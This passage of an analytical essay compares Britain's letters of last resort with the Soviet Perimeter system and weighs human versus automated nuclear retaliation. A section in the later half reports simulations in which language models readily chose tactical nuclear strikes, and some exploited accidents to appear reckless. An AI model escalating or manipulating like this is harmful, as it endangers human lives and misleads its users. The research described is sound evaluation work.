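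Surviving submarines would still need an order to fire. O'Brien proposed several remedies, including mobile command posts and sending American submarines to sea with a letter of last resort. In Lowther and McGiffin's scheme, the president would choose a response before knowing the circumstances, much as a British prime minister does. The main difference is that AI, rather than a submarine captain, would establish whether the attack had happened.

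### Waiting instead of firing

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation so that leaders could respond faster, but Perimeter's designers had nearly the opposite aim. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped build it, said it allowed Soviet leaders to wait.

Yarynich told Thompson that the Soviets had Perimeter "to avoid a tragic mistake." If radar picks up an ambiguous signal and there is no back-up, leaders have a few minutes to choose between launching in response to what may be a false alarm and waiting, in which case they may die before giving the order. With Perimeter switched on, they can wait without giving up retaliation, which remains possible even if the attack is real and kills them. If the signal turns out to be a flock of geese, Thompson wrote, they can relax and the system stands down. Explosions on Soviet soil are also far easier to confirm than distant launches.

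This would also explain why a secret system could be useful. Soviet leaders could feel less pressure to fire even if their enemies had never heard of Perimeter, whereas the Soviet doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* is pointless because nobody has told the Americans about it. In an extract published in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson wrote that the Soviets had built Perimeter partly "to deter themselves".

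Blair's history of the period counts against this argument. He wrote that the Soviet Union built its Dead Hand and also followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. If he was right, Soviet leaders planned to fire early even with the system in place. Podvig, however, thinks the Soviet Union rejected launch on warning. Even if Blair was right, Perimeter could have reduced the pressure to fire without removing it. There is no publicly known crisis in which a Soviet leader waited because the system was on, so the argument rests on its logic and on what the system's designers said they intended.

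### Orders given in advance

The United States also arranged for retaliation without its president. According to Blair, successive presidents gave senior and mid-ranking officers conditional authority to launch, and he called the documents that Dwight Eisenhower signed "letters of last resort". John F. Kennedy's advisers feared they would lead to an unauthorised launch, but Kennedy neither revoked them nor signed new ones. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces, believed he could order a launch if he lost contact with the president.

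Blair contrasted this with the Soviet Union, where the leadership was too attached to central control to delegate authority and turned to automation instead. McGuire thinks Russia has an automated system because it does not trust its people to use the weapons. These explanations fit the silo missiles, which launch without their crews, better than they fit the bunker, where a junior officer might have to decide.

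Leaders in all three countries acted before an attack and left the final step to others. But the systems differ greatly in what the last person knows and how long that person has to decide. A British captain may spend days on checks, while a bunker crew may have only sensor readings and a lost communications link to go on.

The letters are also rigid, because nobody can update them after an attack. The Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* (2019) raised the possibility of a letter naming a target already destroyed, or a country that had nothing to do with the attack. A captain who simply obeyed such a letter would be following a fixed instruction, much as a machine does.

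If having a "human in the loop" means that the weapon cannot be used unless a person takes a positive step at the time, the letters meet that definition. Perimeter meets it when the bunker crew makes the decision, but not in automatic mode.

The official promises are harder to apply. The American promise covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. The letters probably still meet it, because a captain's crew does its own checking. Perimeter might not, even with a crew in charge, because sensors report the explosions and the system itself tests the link to the General Staff. Britain promises human *political* control, but if the prime minister's letter tells the captain to use their own judgement, a naval officer makes the decision and no living politician controls it.

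American officials sometimes accept human supervision in place of a human decision. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, air force and space force officials say that people must be in the loop or at least on it. Being on the loop usually means supervising a system and being able to stop it. Even in automatic mode, Perimeter might meet that standard as long as the General Staff had a working link to it. The General Staff would lose this control if a nuclear attack cut the link, which is the situation Perimeter is meant for.

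In practice, "human in the loop" has meant that people check warning information, deal with technical problems and make the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. But a person can be in the loop without having any real choice. Lin imagined an AI system that processes all the sensor data and gives a national leader a confident recommendation. The leader would know only what the system had reported. Perimeter's crew may have been in much the same position in the 1980s, without any AI.

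### How a secret letter deters

In January 2009 the journalist Ron Rosenbaum argued in Slate that the letters undermined deterrence because Britain was telling the world that it only *might* retaliate. He wrote that "with all due respect to our British cousins, this seems, well, insane".

*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson 2023) set out a related argument for automation, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling. Automatic retaliation doesn't depend on a person staying resolute, so an enemy who knows about it has less reason to test the other side's resolve. Johnson also gave the counterargument that nobody could stop such a system once it was on, and that a fault or a deliberate deception could start a war. The credibility argument doesn't help the Soviet Perimeter much, because Soviet leaders kept it secret.

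Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker gains G if the attack goes unanswered and loses L if the victim retaliates. If the chance of retaliation is p, the attack is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. A rational attacker is deterred when this value is negative, which happens when p is greater than G/(G + L). If the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1 per cent.

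These numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that the attacker cares only about the average result, judges p correctly, and expects either full retaliation or none. It also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by holding back.

The letters could pass this test even if retaliation were very uncertain. If there were an even chance that the prime minister had ordered retaliation, and an even chance that the submarine would survive and its crew carry out the order, p would be 25 per cent. Naval Gazing made a similar point about North Korea. American interceptors have succeeded in about half their tests against the kind of missile North Korea might fire, but a president is unlikely to risk an American city by relying on them.

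The assumption about holding back matters most in a crisis, when an attacker may fear being hit first. If the attacker expects to lose 49 by waiting, the threshold in the same example rises from 1 to 50 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance of retaliation no longer deters it. Blair believed that during the Cold War both superpowers were ready to strike first in a crisis because they doubted they could retaliate after being hit.

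Secrecy also bears on a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka described in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose a leader can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but retaliation would kill innocent people and achieve nothing. It then seems right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. A rational and moral leader may be unable to form that intention, knowing there would be no good reason to act on it later.

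The letters offer a way around this, because an enemy can respond only to what it believes they contain. A prime minister can keep the public threat and privately order restraint, which requires deception but no intention to kill. Kavka's puzzle arises only where a bluff would not be enough. The bluff would fail if attackers concluded that every decent prime minister would order restraint, because p would then fall towards zero. A prime minister known to oppose nuclear weapons could have this problem from the start. The Prindle Institute suggested that Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, might favour an order not to fire.

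Leaders who switched on an automatic Perimeter could not bluff in this way unless they had secretly disabled it. They would avoid Kavka's puzzle because retaliation would no longer depend on anyone's intentions when the time came.

### Who uses the letters in arguments about AI

Writers on AI often cite Perimeter and hardly ever mention the letters. Lowther and McGiffin, Field and Johnson all discuss Perimeter, and Vaddi brought it up on ChinaTalk, but none of them mentions the letters. Shanahan and Lin write at length about human control without using either example. O'Brien mentions the letters in a single sentence. The difference is striking, though this is only a handful of articles and not a count of everything published.

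Rosenbaum wrote about both systems in separate articles, neither about AI. In a 2007 Slate article that did not mention the letters, he followed Blair in describing Perimeter as "semi-automatic" and said that a human still had to make the final push. According to Mental Floss, he became interested in the letters through a BBC documentary broadcast in 2008.

Writers who cite Perimeter describe it differently. Field describes three officers in a bunker launching the command rockets, while Johnson calls it an automated system for launching retaliation. McGuire says only one country has automated the decision. Perimeter is a precedent for letting a machine decide only if Soviet or Russian commanders used its automatic mode, and that remains unproven.

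## What the evidence says about credibility, false alarms and obedience

The disagreement about automation is partly over values, which no experiment can settle, but each side also relies on factual claims. Supporters say automation makes a threat more believable, and opponents say people catch errors a machine would pass on. Both sides must also make an assumption about whether the last person in the chain would obey an order to fire.

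### Does automation make a threat more believable?

The best evidence on the credibility of retaliation would be records of how likely an enemy's planners thought it was, before and after they learned of an automatic system. Such records are unlikely to exist for Perimeter during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union kept the system secret. Researchers have used survey experiments instead.

In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) asked British people to imagine that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at his forces there or send strike aircraft against them. Everyone first read a vague warning with no explicit nuclear threat, then a version in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignores the warning.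 A random half of the public sample read that Putin would decide whether to fire, while the other half read that Russian AI would fire automatically once early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

The first study also told people in the automated group that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence from the later studies, along with the matching one about Putin, because a real system might have an override and the wording made it easier to find a difference between the groups. Few members of parliament (MPs) took part, so each read both versions, in random order.

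| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and date | 800, September 2023 | About 1,060, February 2024 | 117, October 2024 |
| Was the automated threat more believable? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) |
| Did it make people less willing to cross Putin's line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it raise fears of an accidental launch? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

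*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), reports that the public was over 13 points more likely to believe the automated threat. That figure seems to come from the second sample, since the article describes a survey of more than 1,000 people. If so, the effect persisted with the milder wording.

The MPs' answers are harder to interpret because they were more likely to back down when the threat was automated, but did not find it more believable. The nine-point difference is a net change of about ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a computer, which nobody can bargain with. Or MPs may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The study tested neither explanation.

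These experiments were about coercion. In the scenario, Putin is alive, has started the war and threatens to use nuclear weapons first to keep what he has taken. People doubt such a threat because carrying it out would invite retaliation, and automation addresses that doubt. After a decapitation strike, the victim has much less to lose, and an attacker would have other doubts, such as whether any weapons, communications and willing people had survived. Automation might help either more or less in that case. A closer test would describe a decapitation strike to officials and vary only whether a sealed letter, a surviving deputy or a machine would order the response.

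The respondents also knew that the system existed and was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this without showing them the software. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that if automation gives an advantage, governments have a reason to bluff about having it.

A more believable threat doesn't always deter more, either. In the earlier deterrence calculation, a 38 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker whose threshold is 1 per cent, and so is a 50 per cent chance. Raising the chance from 38 to 50 per cent matters only if the attacker's threshold lies between the two, as it might in a crisis.

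### Do people catch errors that machines would pass on?

The best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. Soon after midnight, the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to judge whether the attack was real, and decided it was not. He later told interviewers that he expected a real first strike to use far more than five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flare of missile engines. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he did not pass the warning up the chain of command, but Petrov said he reported it as a false alarm.

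Petrov assessed a warning and had no control over any missile, so Robert Forsyth, the retired submarine commander, goes too far in writing that Petrov "prevented a full-scale nuclear missile launch". Petrov's superiors and the Soviet leaders would still have had to act on the warning, and if Podvig is right about Soviet strategy, they would probably have waited for explosions.

We can also learn almost nothing from one success about how often people fail. Even if officers in Petrov's position wrongly passed on 95 per cent of false alarms, they would stop one in 20, and his could have been one of those. Forsyth cites 13 close calls documented by Chatham House, a British research institute. None led to nuclear use, but even if each had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding disaster in all 13. In reality, the incidents differed,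 and people were not the only safeguard.

A machine could also have rejected the alarm that Petrov judged to be false, if it had been programmed to ignore any attack of fewer than ten missiles unless radar confirmed it. The same program might have failed in 1979, when a training tape simulated a large attack. Petrov's advantage was that he could judge the alarm without a rule written in advance.

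He also distrusted his equipment, which another officer might have trusted. In 2024 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, while those who knew least were slightly averse to it. The participants were not trained warning crews, so the experiment shows that the bias exists but not how strong it would be in a bunker.

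A Soviet example shows how an error can pass from people to a machine and back. In the 1980s Soviet officials used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results then contributed to the alarm of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. People were involved throughout but did not catch the error.

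A proper comparison would give trained officers and machines the same mixture of real and false warnings and count how often each accepted a false warning or rejected a real one. Stories like Petrov's cover only false alarms that somebody stopped. By that measure, an officer who dismissed every warning would have a perfect record, even though that officer would also dismiss a real attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

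Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, behave in nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

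Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times a random "accident" built into the simulation escalated a less extreme nuclear option that GPT-5.2 had picked. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

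Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledged that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result is still worrying, because a leader who receives a missile warning has only minutes to decide.

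Two tests from August 2026 used single questions instead of long games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent in the last round of a game. Five of them recommended a launch in nearly every condition. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs with an English prompt, but in only 17 per cent with the same prompt in Japanese. In a further test, Claude's side was already winning and the prompt stayed in English. Launch recommendations fell from 93 to 37 per cent when Claude had to reason in Japanese.

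Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger test for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, five times each, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models threatened to use them much more often, and threats and use together made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The models chose threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

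The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

The studies give such different rates partly because they count different things. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the design of the tests must account for much of the remaining difference. Touchent told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win and that the enemy could not retaliate, whereas Payne's models faced an opponent who kept escalating.

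Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so none of this shows that people would do better. They cite an earlier study in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a war game between the United States and China, but that game had no nuclear options. Developers have also released newer versions of most of the models tested.

These studies measured what models recommend, and none tested whether a model can recognise a false warning. Payne's simulation came closest. It sometimes created an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and it told only that player. The opponent could not tell the accident from a deliberate attack, and some models that had an accident tried to gain an advantage from looking reckless.

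Perimeter's automatic checks should give the same result each time they receive the same readings. They go wrong when a sensor is faulty or when something happens that the designers did not foresee, and engineers can at least test for faulty sensors. A language model used as an adviser can weigh information that nobody planned for, but its advice may change with the wording or language of the prompt, or from one run to the next.

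An automatic trigger is dangerous because little or nothing can stop its error from causing a launch. The danger from an AI adviser depends on how readily leaders accept its advice, since someone has to act on its mistake. The simulations are therefore more informative about AI that helps leaders assess a crisis than about an automatic Dead Hand.

### Would the last person obey?

No submarine captain or bunker crew has ever received a real order to retaliate, and exercises can't show whether a crew would obey one. British crews regularly practise the whole sequence up to a simulated launch, which tests whether they are able to fire. But according to Gower, the exercise messages use separate encryption and dummy information so that nobody can confuse them with a real order.

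The most direct British testimony comes from Forsyth, second-in-command of the Polaris submarine HMS *Repulse* from 1972 to 1974, according to The Herald. He says that he and his captain agreed not to fire unless they had "positive indications that UK was under attack". He wrote in the naval magazine Warships IFR that if an order arrived and nothing else suggested an attack, they would pause the countdown, discuss it and possibly "phone home". They joked that hearing the radio soap opera *The Archers* as usual would mean all was well.

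Gower called this insubordination. He wrote that the two men had secretly added a test to the prime minister's orders and left a "gaping hole" in British and NATO security. He argued that the test was also the wrong one, because Britain's missiles help to defend NATO and a prime minister could properly order a launch after a nuclear attack on an ally. He wrote that a captain had "no latitude" to delay or refuse an authenticated order, and that any check on the BBC belonged only to the last-resort procedure, when no order could arrive.

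Forsyth answered that a captain remains legally responsible for his actions. He cited the fourth of the Nuremberg Principles, drawn from the trials of Nazi leaders, under which superior orders are no excuse if "a moral choice was in fact possible". A captain who must turn a key has such a choice. He also cited Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It allows orders as a defence only if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

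Gower replied that captains do not know their targets and cannot judge whether a strike is lawful, so responsibility lies with the prime minister, who has legal advisers. Forsyth objected that the Nuremberg Principles make no such exception, and that the government's legal advice can be wrong, as he believes it was over Iraq in 2003. Ignorance does help a captain under Article 33, unless the strike amounts to genocide or a crime against humanity. The legal dispute therefore depends largely on what the missiles would hit.

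Gower's defence of the captain is weakest for the letters of last resort. He accepts that whether a nuclear strike is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time. A prime minister writing a letter on taking office cannot take advice on those circumstances, as they could before giving an ordinary order.

Forsyth was recalling conversations from more than 40 years earlier, and his accounts differ on whether he and his captain thought a second strike was lawful. In Warships IFR he wrote that they had agreed it was, but in his exchange with Gower he said they knew it would be well outside humanitarian law. In both accounts, they were prepared to fire if Britain had been attacked. He also recalled that several officers asked not to serve on missile submarines, which suggests that some of those most likely to refuse an order to fire were never in a position to receive one.

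Valery Yarynich told Thompson that if a series of accidents caused Perimeter to falsely detect a war, a person would still have to act. When Thompson asked what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Perimeter was supposed to assure Soviet leaders that, in the words of the former space official Alexander Zheleznyakov, "there still would be revenge." But an officer who is free to refuse to launch makes retaliation less certain as well as a mistaken launch less likely, because he might also refuse after a real attack.

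How much human judgment reduces the certainty of retaliation depends on what the person can check. Forsyth's rule would have stopped many mistaken launches while barely reducing the chance of retaliation for an attack on Britain, since a real attack would leave plenty of signs. Its main drawback would have been in responding to an attack on an ally. An officer in Perimeter's bunker can probably check far less, so if he hesitates, he is about as likely to hold back after a real attack as after a false alarm.

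Prime ministers have said little about what they would do, and most of what they say in office is weak evidence. Theresa May told the House of Commons in July 2016 that she would be prepared to authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 people, but a prime minister who had privately ordered restraint would have good reason to say the same. Keir Starmer watched a launch drill aboard HMS *Vanguard* in March 2025 and saw where the crew keeps the launch key (The Japan Times, 2025), but the visit is not evidence of what he wrote in his letters. James Callaghan said he would have used the weapon if he had felt it necessary. His statement is somewhat better evidence because he made it after leaving office, when it could no longer affect what an enemy expected of him.
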